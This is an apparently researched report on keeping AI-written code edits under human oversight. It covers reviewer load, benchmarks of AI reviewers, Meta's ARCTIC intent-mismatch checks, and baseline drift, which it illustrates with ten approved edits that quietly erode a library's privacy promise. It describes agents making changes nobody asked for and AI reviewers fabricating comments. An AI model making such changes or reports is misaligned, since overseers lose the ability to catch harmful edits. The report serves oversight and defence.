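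Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,100 blog posts and online discussions, in which developers repeatedly wrote that heavy review loads lead to skimming and that reading AI-written code for hours is more tiring than writing code. These are opinions, some of them from companies that sell review tools, but they are consistent with the jEdit results on reviewing time.

An edit-only rule limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and receives 20 edits, which allows half an hour for each. If an AI system increases that to 60 edits of the same size, each gets ten minutes. A team can prevent this by also limiting how many edits may wait for one reviewer at a time and having the AI system stop when that limit is reached.

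## Do AI reviewers also do better on small changes?

A team with too few human reviewers can also have an AI system review changes, as many projects on GitHub already do. The size of a change probably still affects how well AI reviewers do, even though they don't get tired, but the most striking figure for this effect also reflects differences other than size.

### How researchers score an AI review

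Researchers usually compare an AI reviewer's comments with the issues that people raised about the same change. Two reviewers rarely use the same words, so another AI model acts as a judge and decides which comments describe the same problem. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's comments that match a human-flagged issue. Recall is the share of human-flagged issues that the AI reviewer found. F1 combines the two:

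F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose people flagged ten issues in a pull request, and an AI reviewer writes eight comments, four of which match those issues. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 0.44. An F1 of 1 would mean it found all ten issues and raised nothing else.

Recall resembles review effectiveness, but it counts only the issues that people noticed, and people miss many. Some of the four unmatched comments may therefore be right. If two of them describe real issues that people missed, the change had 12 issues and the AI reviewer found six. Its precision is then 75%, its recall 50% and its F1 0.60.

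Such oversights are common. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 issues that people had raised in 200 pull requests. Six AI models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the comments. This added 1,114 genuine issues, nearly three for every one in the original list. A benchmark based only on the human comments would have counted all of these as false alarms. The longer list has its own bias, though, because all five models later tested on it were among the six that had helped to write it.

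### A fifteenfold drop

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared five models on 150 code changes. In 100 of these, the researchers had planted a familiar kind of bug in a short piece of template code. The other 50 were real bug fixes from eight open-source projects. The best-scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did far worse on long changes:

| Length of diff | Changes tested | Source | F1 |
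|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 lines | 92 | all planted | 0.66 |
| 10 to 50 lines | 10 | 8 planted, 2 real | 0.80 |
| 50 to 150 lines | 34 | all real | 0.07 |
| Over 150 lines | 14 | all real | 0.04 |

F1 falls by a factor of 15 from the first row to the last. But the short changes are all artificial and the long ones are all real, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from length and how much from the artificial bugs being easier. Only the last two rows compare real changes with each other. F1 falls by about 40% between them, but the last row has just 14 changes.

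The answer key for the real changes is also a problem, because a program marked the passages that each bug fix had removed or altered as the locations of bugs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of these passages may be refactoring. A reviewer that rightly ignored a harmless rearrangement would lose marks, and this is more likely to happen in a long change. In a separate test of 50 real pull requests, for which people had selected the correct comments, the same model scored 0.36, compared with 0.07 on the real changes in the main test. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but much of the apparent drop in performance probably comes from the answer key.

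### Half an issue per pull request

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *SWR-Bench* that AI reviewers find a smaller share of the issues when there are more to find. They collected 1,000 pull requests, half with known issues, from 12 Python projects. One of the better tools they tested, PR-Review running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 38% of the issues in pull requests with one issue, 24% in those with two, 16% in those with three and 12% in those with four.

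Multiplying each rate by the number of issues gives the average number the tool found, which was 0.38 when there was one issue and between 0.47 and 0.49 when there were two, three or four. The tool also wrote only slightly more comments, about 1.6 per pull request with four issues compared with 1.3 with one. The people in the Cisco study similarly found a limited number of defects per hour, however much code they had. The tool's results are grouped by number of issues rather than number of lines, but longer changes usually have more issues.

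Unlike a person, an AI reviewer can easily review the same change afresh. Zeng and colleagues ran the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times on each pull request and had it merge its reports. Recall rose from 14% to 30%, while precision stayed at about 17%. A program can also divide a long diff and give the AI reviewer one piece at a time, as Kumar and colleagues recommend. So a team that relies on AI reviewers may get some of the benefit of small changes without making the author write them. But a reviewer that reads the pieces separately would miss defects that depend on more than one piece, and somebody would still have to sort through the false alarms.

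These studies tested models from early 2026 or before, some from 2024, and newer models probably find more issues. On Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 found 36% of all issues and 65% of those that affected how the program behaved, compared with 28% and 44% for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5's precision was about the same as GPT-4o's, at 15%.

### Why more context can make a review worse

People need to see code outside a diff to notice that a change breaks it, and the same should be true of AI reviewers. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false alarms about program behaviour and concluded that the tool raised 48 of them because it didn't take the surrounding code into account. In one case, it warned that a variable might have the wrong type, although the same change had set the type explicitly. It raised another 17 because it treated any large modification as a risk, which suggests that large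 changes may attract more false alarms.

However, supplying more code doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench*, by a different Kumar (2026), collected 350 pull requests with human review comments and tested eight models on 100 of them. Working from the diff, the models found 21% to 31% of the human-flagged issues (the abstract gives the lower end as 15%). The judge could label an unmatched comment "plausible" if it made a correct observation, and used "fabricated" only for comments that were wrong or referred to code that wasn't there. Depending on the model, 19% to 42% of comments were fabricated.

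The prompts for these models did not always include the whole diff. They contained an AI-written summary and the changed lines from at most four files, while half of the pull requests in the collection changed six or more. A model could therefore miss an issue because the prompt left out the file containing it. This would happen mostly with large changes, so the low recall is partly a result of the four-file limit.

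Kumar then also gave the models code from around the changes, and all eight scored worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 0.19 to 0.14 on a scale that rewards finding issues and penalises fabrication and repetition. Its score for issues visible in the changed lines hardly moved, but its score for issues that depended on the surrounding code fell from 0.22 to 0.10, the opposite of what one would expect. Adding an outline of the tests lowered most models' scores a little further.

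Kumar thinks the code surrounding the changed lines drew the models' attention away from them. That is plausible, and length alone is an unlikely cause, since the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens.

Added code did help in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to list every issue in each of 1,438 small changes, of at most 20 lines, to programs in the language Go. A second model then revised the code separately for each issue listed. The review counted as a success if at least one of these revisions exactly matched the one that the human reviewer's comment had prompted.

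| Code shown besides the change | Average lines added | Successful reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.8% |
| Random passages from files in the same commit | 149 | 23.0% |
| The surrounding function and similar passages from the same commit | 149 | 25.6% |
| The same, plus definitions and uses of the names in the change | 216 | 24.9% |

Adding well-chosen code as context raised the success rate by 3.8 percentage points, three times as much as adding the same amount of random code. Adding another kind of context lowered it slightly. The human reviewers' comments succeeded only 36% of the time because the second model often failed to make the right revision, so the best AI result is closer to human performance than it looks. But the AI reviewer had about four attempts per change, while the human comment had only one.

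The two studies displayed the extra code differently. Kumar took it from the version before the change and presented it separately from the diff, so a model could see an old function beside a fragment of its replacement. Sun and colleagues took it from the version after the change. Where an extra passage overlapped with the changes under review, they marked the added and removed lines in place. Kumar suggests trying such markers.

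The studies also score mistakes differently. Kumar's scale penalises a model for making things up, but Sun and colleagues' measure doesn't penalise wrong comments. With the best context, the model's lists grew from 3.1 comments to 4.1, and a longer list is more likely to include the right comment. Adding random code also lengthened the lists, to 3.9 comments, which may be why it seemed to help. A reviewer that had to act on every comment might find the added context less useful than the table suggests.

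The results of Zhang and colleagues fall between the two. Adding three retrieved passages with a similar meaning to the prompt changed F1 by less than one percentage point for each of the five models. Letting the models work as agents that looked up code themselves had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision rose from 9% to 40%, but its recall fell from 43% to 10%, and none of the other four models found more than 5% of the issues. Oversight depends on catching the rare bad edit, so Claude's loss in recall would outweigh its gain in precision if nobody else read the change.

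The study by Sun and colleagues is the most relevant to bounded edits because its changes were so short. Still, the AI reviewer did best when it was also given about 150 lines of other code, more than seven times the length of the longest edit. Limiting the size of edits leaves more room for this context but doesn't remove the need for it.

### Checking an edit against the request

A limit on an edit's purpose helps only if someone can tell whether the edit keeps to it. Meta has built a system called ARCTIC to check this. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and what happened when developers used it.

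Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to forgive the first two days of a library fine, and the agent does this but also removes the cap on fines. ARCTIC handles the change in four steps:

1. One model reads the developer's conversation with the agent, the agent's plan and any linked documents, but not the code. It infers the request: charge nothing for the first two days.
2. Another model reads the code change without its description or the conversation, and translates it back into words: it adds a two-day grace period and removes the cap.
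3. A third step compares the two texts. It scores the intent mismatch from 0 to 100, taking account of requests the agent did not carry out and changes nobody asked for.
4. A component called Spotlight picks out the few parts of the diff that most need a person's attention.

The separation in the first two steps makes sense because an agent's description of its own work may repeat the request even when the code doesn't fulfil it. However, ARCTIC ignores unrequested changes that it classifies as beneficial. This may suit Meta's developers, but it means ARCTIC would miss some over-editing.

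In offline tests on 121 changes, the inferred requests matched those a researcher had written quite well, with an F1 of 0.86. On another 118 changes, ARCTIC rated the mismatch on a five-level scale and chose the same level as a human rater 64% of the time. Most of its errors were small. It was good at recognising changes that matched the request almost perfectly or hardly at all, but poor at telling moderate mismatches from significant ones.

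Spotlight was much weaker. On 208 changes with known problems, it found about 10% of the issues that people had raised, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer, even though the researchers had removed every issue that couldn't be recognised from the diff. Spotlight made no comment on 42% of these changes. The reported averages imply that it also made no comment on about 62% of the 90 changes without known problems. The absence of a comment is therefore only weak evidence that a change is sound.

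This matters because in spring 2026 Meta began letting some authors approve their own changes before anyone else had reviewed them, as long as ARCTIC's checks raised no concern. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to these changes. But developers later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Both rates are low, and a handful of reverts could account for the difference. Still, one would expect changes that had passed extra checks to be reverted less often than average.

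Seeing the mismatch score may have led authors to reduce the mismatch. Across 193 revised changes, the mismatch fell by an average of 11.8 points between versions, and by 5.8 points more for authors who saw the score than for those who did not. But authors chose whether to use the new display, so those who saw the score may have been more careful anyway. The evidence for the difference is also borderline. The reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from the score, and a second test gave 0.063.

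Maddila and colleagues do not break down any of these results by the size of the change. Comparing a short request with a short edit should be easier than comparing a day's conversation with a thousand lines of code, but their figures don't show this. An edit can also match the request closely and still be unsafe, as Debian's edit showed.

### Restricting the form of the code

A team could also make code easier to check by restricting how an AI system writes it. Winninger (2026) tested this in *Steerability via constraints*, using two versions of a 500-line Python program that did the same thing. The strict version stated exactly what kind of data each function accepted and returned, prevented many values from changing once set, and kept the rules the code had to obey next to the code. Automatic tools enforced much of this. The other version followed ordinary Python conventions and kept its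 rules in a separate file.

Both versions had the same 11 planted flaws. A small open model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, reviewed the program one function at a time, checking one thing per pass, such as whether the function matched its description. In half of the tests, the model also saw a documentation tool's short descriptions of related code.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
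| Strict code | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The strict rules and the tool each helped the model find three more flaws than it found with neither, and together they helped it find four more. Their benefits seem to overlap because both show the reviewer what a function should do. With both aids, about 96% of the model's findings were correct, compared with all of them when it had neither.

The removed sort in the library program shows why this might work. In a stricter style, the diff would look like this:

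```diff
 def open_loans(member: Member) -> list[Loan]:
     """Return the member's loans, earliest due date first."""
-    return sorted(member.loans, key=due_date)
+    return member.loans
```

The new code no longer guarantees the order stated in the description. A reviewer can see the contradiction without knowing that the reminder function exists, so a delocalised defect has become a local one. This works only if somebody has written the guarantee down and the AI system is not free to change it in the same edit.

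The experiment used only one artificial program and one reviewing model, and Winninger calls the results preliminary. They also depend heavily on the instructions. In an earlier trial with eight flaws, the model looked for everything in a single pass. It found five flaws in the ordinary code without the tool, but only four in the strict code with it. It tended to report the first problem it found and stop, much like the tool that found half an issue per pull request. The strict code helped only once the model was given separate, narrow questions.

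Restricting form may help as much as restricting size, but none of these studies compared the two directly. The rise from six flaws to ten looks larger than the advantage of small changes in the jEdit experiment, but the code, flaws and reviewers all differed. The two restrictions also work well together. A reviewer can safely read a small piece by itself only if it includes its assumptions about the rest of the program, and strict rules require more of those assumptions to be written in the code.

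Strict rules have drawbacks that a size limit doesn't. Somebody has to rewrite an old baseline to meet them, which is itself a large change to vetted code. The rules might also make it harder for an AI system to write working code, though Winninger did not test this. But they can apply to a whole new file as easily as to a three-line edit, so a team that can enforce them has less reason to forbid AI systems from writing new files.

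## What happens to a vetted baseline after many approved edits?

Each approved edit becomes part of the artifact that the next edit changes. After fifty edits, somebody has approved every change, but perhaps nobody has checked the current version as a whole. Baseline drift is the growing difference between the current artifact and the vetted baseline. Software has to change, so drift isn't a fault in itself, but the original check covers less and less of the program people are using.

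### Ten edits to one promise

Suppose the library promises its members that it forgets who borrowed a book as soon as the book is back. In the vetted baseline, the last line of this function keeps the promise:

```python
def return_book(loan):
    loan.book.available = True
    delete(loan)
```

Over the next year an AI system makes ten edits, and a different person reviews and approves each one:

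1. Keep the record for a week, so that staff can ask about damage.
2. Keep it for a month, because staff often notice damage late.
3. Move these records to an archive, so that the loans page loads faster.
4. Keep records with unpaid fines until the member pays.
5. Let staff search the archive by name.
6. Add the book's subject to each record, for a report on what people read.
7. Keep records for a year, so that the report covers every season.
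8. Use the archive to suggest books to members.
9. Delete expired records weekly instead of nightly, to spare the server.
10. Pause the weekly deletion while the library moves to a new database.

Nobody remembers to restart the deletion, so the library now has a permanent, searchable archive of what its members read. Every edit was small and did what somebody had asked for, so a check for intent mismatch would have found nothing. But a reviewer would probably have refused the whole archive if the AI system had proposed it in one request.

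The tenth reviewer compared the program with its previous version and saw one line that paused a weekly job. A cumulative diff compares the current program with the baseline instead. Its most important part is short:

```diff
 def return_book(loan):
     loan.book.available = True
-    delete(loan)
+    archive(loan, subject=loan.book.subject)
```

The missing deletion is easy to see here. The ordinary diff helps a reviewer decide whether the latest edit is acceptable given everything before it, while the cumulative diff helps them decide whether the people who accepted the baseline would also accept the result. The cumulative diff also leaves out anything that one edit added and a later one removed, so it can be much shorter than the ten separate diffs combined.

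### Medical devices that resemble earlier devices

Regulators in the United States have used a similar chain of comparisons for medical devices since 1976. A manufacturer can usually get a moderate-risk device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Most such devices need no clinical trial. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so a new product can differ a great deal from the last device in the chain that anyone tested in patients.

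In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared ProteGen, a sling for treating urinary incontinence. Its manufacturer recalled it in 1999 after many patients had complications. By then another company had already used ProteGen as the predicate (the earlier device a new one is compared to) for its own sling, which in turn became a predicate for others. The recall did not cancel the clearances that depended on ProteGen. The second sling did fairly well in later trials, so a predicate's failure doesn't prove that the devices cleared through it are bad, but it does remove one reason to trust them.

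The ASR XL, an artificial hip, also reached American patients without a clinical trial. Its manufacturer recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded that clearance by comparison could not establish that a device was safe and effective. The committee recommended replacing the clearance system, but the FDA kept it.

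These cases are notorious, but most of the many thousands of clearances caused no such trouble. Software teams also have an advantage over the FDA because they keep every earlier version and can compare the current one with any of them in seconds.

### Twenty edits to one document

In the library example, every edit worked as intended. AI systems also damage documents by accident, and without checks the damage accumulates. In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark with documents from 52 fields, including recipes, chess, music notation and Python code.

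Each edit in the benchmark comes with a second edit that reverses it. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per category and then merge the files back together. If it does both steps perfectly, it ends up with the original ledger. A program can therefore measure how much content survived without anyone writing a reference answer. The researchers put 19 models through ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, and started a new session for each interaction.

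By the end, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The result varied greatly by field. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, from May 2026, gives losses of 19% to 34% for strong models across all the fields, but under 1% on average for Python. The 25% average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a Python program, and a better one for a contract or a recipe collection.

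The May note also describes the benchmark as a stress test. Nobody checked the document between steps, while many real systems include automatic checks or human oversight. The losses therefore measure the damage reviewers would have to catch, and a team with good reviewers should lose less content. The models have also improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o preserved 15% of the content, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%.

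Two other results support making small edits to small artifacts. GPT 5.2 did worse on edits that rearranged a whole document than on local ones, such as replacing a piece of text. A diff is also least useful after a rearrangement, because nearly every line appears to have changed. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 had preserved 91% of the content in 1,000-token documents but only 60% in 10,000-token documents.

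Letting models edit through tools did not help them preserve documents. GPT 5.4 preserved 68.3% of the content when it could run Python code and write files, compared with 71.5% when it returned the whole document. The other three models tested this way also did worse with tools. However, GPT 5.4 still wrote out files by hand about half of the time, and Microsoft cautions that the tools were simpler than those in commercial systems. The experiment doesn't show how the models would have done if they had been forced to submit patches instead of whole files.

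### Why the losses slow down

Claude 4.6 Opus scored 94.2 out of 100 after the first round trip. If each of the ten round trips had preserved the same share of what was left, the final score would have been:

100 × 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 55

Claude lost 5.8% on the first round trip and an average of 2.8% on each of the other nine, finishing with a score of 73.1. A team that projected the damage from one or two edits forward at a constant rate would have greatly overestimated the total.

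This could happen even if the model's editing did not improve. Suppose a quarter of the documents lose 23.2% of their content on every round trip and the rest lose nothing. The average after one round trip is again 94.2, but after ten it is about 77, because the fragile documents have little left and the others are still intact. The differences between fields suggest that something like this happened, though repeating similar edits may also have contributed.

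Most of the damage also came from sudden large losses. About 86% of Claude's total loss came from round trips that each lost at least ten points, and half of its runs had no such loss. A large loss in one edit is easier for a reviewer to notice than a tiny loss in every edit, but a reviewer who has approved many harmless edits may not be expecting it.

When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60 and was still falling. An average doesn't show which of a team's documents are fragile, so the team would have to compare each one with its baseline.

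### Complexity collects in a few functions

A program can pass its tests and still become harder to review. When an AI system repeatedly adds code to the same function, each diff may be short, but the next reviewer has to understand a longer function. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured this with a score they call structural erosion:

mass of a function = complexity × √(number of lines)

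erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly one more than the number of decisions (such as `if` statements) it contains. Erosion ranges from 0, when no function exceeds the limit, to 1, when every function does.

Suppose a program has ten functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, and erosion is zero. Then a series of edits expands one function to a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, which gives it a mass of 72. The other nine still have a total mass of 144, so erosion is now 72 ÷ 216, or one third. The score can change abruptly because the limit is sharp. At a complexity of 10, the function would not have counted toward erosion, but one or two more `if` statements would have pushed it over the limit.

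The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage and then extends it as the requirements grow. Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a single helper function would have been enough. A reviewer might reasonably have accepted each new pair because it followed the pattern of the last.

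Orlanski and colleagues also measured the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose in 53% of them, so drift is common without AI too. Its average level was 0.34 in the projects' latest versions and 0.68 in the agents' programs. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but this figure deserves less weight because the steps aren't equivalent. Each agent step was a whole new set of requirements, while each step in the human projects was the interval between two randomly sampled versions, which may contain more or less work.

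Agents started with better code when a prompt listed bad habits to avoid or told them to plan first. With the list of bad habits, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But quality generally kept declining at about the same rate as without the prompts, by 1.3 percentage points per stage. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to finish when it had the list. Either prompt also reduced the share of stages at which GPT 5.5's program passed every test, old and new, from 14.8% to 9.2% or slightly lower.

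Newer models have not solved the problem. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passes the largest share of stages in this strict sense, at 16.3%. Its erosion is 0.56 and Claude Fable 5.1's is 0.47, both above the human average. Erosion seems to depend on how much effort a model spends, since Claude Opus 5.5's is 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at very high effort. The leaderboard gives only average levels, so it is unclear whether the newer models decline more slowly.

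This benchmark's results cover only code that agents start in an empty folder and then extend themselves, with no human review at any stage. A well-organised baseline might slow the decline by giving the agent good code to imitate.

### Starting from code that people wrote

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 established Java projects that had begun using agents with 77 similar projects that had not. They followed each for up to six months after adoption and counted structural problems, such as parts of a program that depend on each other in a circle.

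The number of these problems hardly changed (up 1.1%, well within what chance could produce), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. So existing structure does not necessarily decay within months of a project adopting an agent. But Larsen and Moghaddam also cite a study by He and colleagues, which found that code complexity rose by 41% in 806 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Apparently, a program's overall structure can remain sound while its individual functions become harder to read.

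Benchmarks that start from human-written code show more immediate damage. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 100 tasks based on real projects. Each task required up to 20 rounds of changes and covered work that had taken people an average of 233 days. Most models broke working code in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. This standard is demanding because a test that failed in one round counted even if the model fixed the fault in the next.

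The most informative comparison is in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The changes were small, typically 17 lines in one file, so they resemble bounded edits. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from code containing the developers' earlier changes and once from code containing its own. The task and tests were the same each time, so any consistent difference in results had to come from the starting code.

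The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the program passed the tests for the new change and for all earlier ones:

| Agent's own starting code | Attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The whole disadvantage comes from cases in which the agent's earlier work had already failed a test. The 1.9% is low partly because success required the agent to repair the old fault, which nobody had told it about, as well as make the new change. But agents also completed the new change less often in these cases, by 7.6 percentage points. When their earlier work had passed its tests, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers' code.

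These results are encouraging for an edit-only rule because they suggest that good tests can stop much of the damage from spreading. But they cover at most two earlier edits. They also measure how well an agent can continue the work, so a person might still find the agent's code harder to review.

Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, followed a much longer chain. Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to each of two versions of an existing Java application, one built with the widely used Spring framework and the other with OfficeFloor, which Sagenschneider works on. In some runs the agent received only the change requests. In others it also received instructions or automatic feedback about the code's structure, or a second AI agent reviewed each change.

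The agent implemented each new rule correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet in most comparisons, the attempts to improve structure reduced the share of versions that passed every test up to that point. A high success rate on individual edits can hide problems in the artifact as a whole. If each of 60 edits had an independent 1% chance of introducing a lasting fault, the chance of at least one by the end would be 45%.

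Reviewers can cause drift too. In the OfficeFloor version, instructions to the agent barely affected how the code was arranged, but the AI reviewer's suggestions gradually concentrated the code in fewer places. Each suggestion may have been sensible, and the resulting code took fewer resources to work on, but nobody had decided to organise the program that way.

### When AI wrote the baseline

An edit-only rule assumes that people have checked the baseline, and many people will also assume that a human wrote it. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That figure covers only new contributions, but Claude's share of all the code gradually approaches it as new code replaces old. If edits replace a randomly chosen 1% of a program's lines each week, about 59% of the original lines remain after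 a year and 35% after two.

AI-written code can be part of a vetted baseline if people have checked and accepted it. But while a person who writes code has usually thought about every line before the review begins, the reviewer of AI-written code may be the first person to do so. If that reviewer skims, there may be nobody who understands the code. If another AI system did the review, as often happened on GitHub, "human-vetted" may mean only that a person pressed the merge button.

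Larger design decisions can also enter the baseline unnoticed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an argument by Konrad and colleagues that coding agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews. In the library's case, creating an archive was such a decision, although it was introduced as a way to speed up a page.

Version-control software records who last changed each line but not who last read it carefully. A team that relies on its baseline would do well to record, for each file, which version people last checked in full, who checked it and what they checked it for. Without such a record, the team can't assume that a file has been vetted, however long it has been in use.

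### Keeping track of the distance

Cumulative diffs are the cheapest remedy. With Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built around, a team can label the vetted version and later compare the current one (called `HEAD`) with it:

```bash
git tag vetted                      # after people have checked everything
git diff --stat vetted HEAD         # how much each file has changed since
git diff vetted HEAD -- loans.py    # all changes to one file
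```

A cumulative diff can grow too large to review in one sitting. Ten edits of 20 lines can add up to 200 lines, the usual recommended size for one review, and a hundred edits can far exceed it. It makes sense to read the cumulative diff often for a few important files, such as those that handle passwords or personal data, and less often for the rest.

A team can also set a drift budget, a limit on how far the artifact may move from the baseline before the AI system has to stop and wait for somebody to read the cumulative diff. Unlike the line budget described earlier, which limits each edit, a drift budget limits the sum of the edits. A natural size for it is whatever a person can review carefully in one sitting.

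Dividing the number of problems by the amount of code can make a growing program look healthier. In the study by Larsen and Moghaddam, this ratio fell by 6.7% only because there was more code. An agent could similarly lower SlopCodeBench's erosion score by adding many simple functions and leaving the tangled one alone. Counting lines is harder to distort, but the library's guarantee failed in a function where only one line had changed. For functions that a guarantee depends on, the budget should be zero, so that any change triggers a comparison with the baseline.

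Fixed regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works, have the best evidence behind them. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents make sure all earlier tests pass before they treat a change as complete. The tests need to cover what the baseline promised as well as what it happened to do:

```python
def test_library_forgets_returned_loans():
    loan = lend(book, member)
    return_book(loan)
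    assert not records_linking(member, book)
```

This test would have failed at the first of the ten edits. Somebody would then have had to decide whether keeping records for a week was an acceptable exception and, if so, change the test to allow it. The second edit would have made the revised test fail too. The tests must be changeable, because people sometimes want the old behaviour to change. But if only a person can change them, somebody has to decide openly each time to weaken the promise. Tests don't cover promises that nobody thought to write down.

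Scheduled re-vetting, in which people check the whole current artifact again, can find problems that no diff or test reveals. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews keep a program's design coherent better than inspecting individual changes does. The ten edits to the library's program support this, since no single diff contained the problem. But they aren't a reason to stop reviewing individual changes, which is how a team would catch an ordinary mistake before it did harm.

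The main obstacle to re-vetting a whole baseline is the time it takes. At 500 lines an hour, a 6,000-line program takes 12 hours to read, and people shouldn't do that in one go. A team could instead re-vet one part each month, starting with the parts that have changed most or would do the most damage if they failed. It would also need to review occasionally how the parts fit together, because separate readings could miss defects that show up only when several parts are read together.

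No experiment seems to have compared these remedies, so a team has to choose partly by how much work each one takes. Running tests and measuring the cumulative diff take almost no effort, so a team can do both after every edit. Full re-vetting takes enough work that a busy team may do it badly. That would be worse than postponing it, because re-vetting makes the current version the new baseline and resets the drift budget. If the reviewer only confirms that the library's program works, the archive becomes part of the vetted baseline, and no later cumulative diff will show that the program once deleted those records. The reviewer therefore needs the original promise to members as well as the code, and should preferably be someone who approved none of the ten edits.

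## How many fewer defects would get through under an edit-only rule?

Nobody has measured this, but the earlier formula for escaped defects, with the number of defects split into two factors, gives a simple model:

escaped defects = new lines × defects per line × (1 − review effectiveness)

New lines are the lines nobody has vetted, which means the changed lines of an edit or every line of a from-scratch artifact. Defects per line is the average number of mistakes the AI system makes per new line. The last term is still the share of those mistakes that the reviewer misses. The results below are illustrations, not measurements.

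### One edit or a whole new program

Suppose an AI system has to change a 490-line program and can either edit 31 lines or rewrite the whole program. Suppose it makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 lines either way. In the jEdit experiment, the small change was also 31 lines long and change A was 490, so we can use the detection rates that Baum and colleagues measured.

| | Edit | New program |
|---|---|---|
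| New lines | 31 | 490 |
| Defects present | 0.62 | 9.8 |
| Share missed | 41% | 65% |
| Defects escaped | 0.25 | 6.4 |

About 25 times fewer defects get through review with the edit. The rate of 20 per 1,000 is invented, but any other rate would give the same ratio. A factor of about 16 comes from having less new code (490 ÷ 31), and only about 1.6 comes from better detection (65 ÷ 41).

Participants actually missed 1.24 defects in the small change and 5.84 in change A, a smaller gap than the model gives. The gap was smaller because the small change contained 97 defects per 1,000 lines and change A only 18. The model uses a single defect rate because these densities mostly reflect what the researchers chose to plant. However, the model may understate the gain in detection. Participants missed the swapped inputs 24% of the time in the small change and about 64% of the time in change A. With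 those figures, the edit's overall advantage would be a factor of about 42.

### The same 490 lines in small pieces

The factor of 16 exists only because the edit contains less work. A new library feature that takes 490 lines would still take 490 lines if written as edits, but the team could divide them into 16 reviews of about 31 lines each. If reviewers then found 59% of the defects, 4.0 would escape instead of 6.4, a reduction of a little over a third.

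Reading at the pace of the small review would take about 134 minutes instead of 24. Reviewers find a defect every seven minutes in the single long review, but they would find only 2.4 more in the extra 110 minutes, or one every 47 minutes. The extra time may be worth spending on software that controls a pacemaker but not on a library's monthly report. Even this gain might come from the additional time rather than from splitting the change, since nobody in the experiment spent 134 minutes on a large change in one piece.

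Most of the benefit therefore comes from the code that the AI system doesn't write. An edit-only rule helps a lot when the alternative is to regenerate working code. When a task needs hundreds of new lines anyway, the rule offers only the smaller gain from short reviews, and reviewers spend more time to get it.

### Do edits contain more defects per line?

The model assumes that a line in an edit is as likely to be wrong as a line in a new program. But someone who edits old code has to make the change fit assumptions that other people made, perhaps years ago.

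Purushothaman and Perry, in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, studied a decade of changes to a nearly two-million-line part of Lucent's telephone-switching software. They counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines. Fewer than 4% of one-line changes were faulty, compared with about 50% of those affecting more than 500 lines. One-line changes look much riskier per line, since 500 times the code brought only about 12 times the risk.

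A 31-line edit lies somewhere between. For the risk to rise from 4% to 50%, it has to grow by about a third each time the length doubles. If it grows at that rate throughout, a 490-line change is about three times as likely to be faulty as a 31-line one, and the edit's overall advantage falls from a factor of 25 to about 5. This probably understates the advantage, because a long change may contain several errors and still count as one faulty change.

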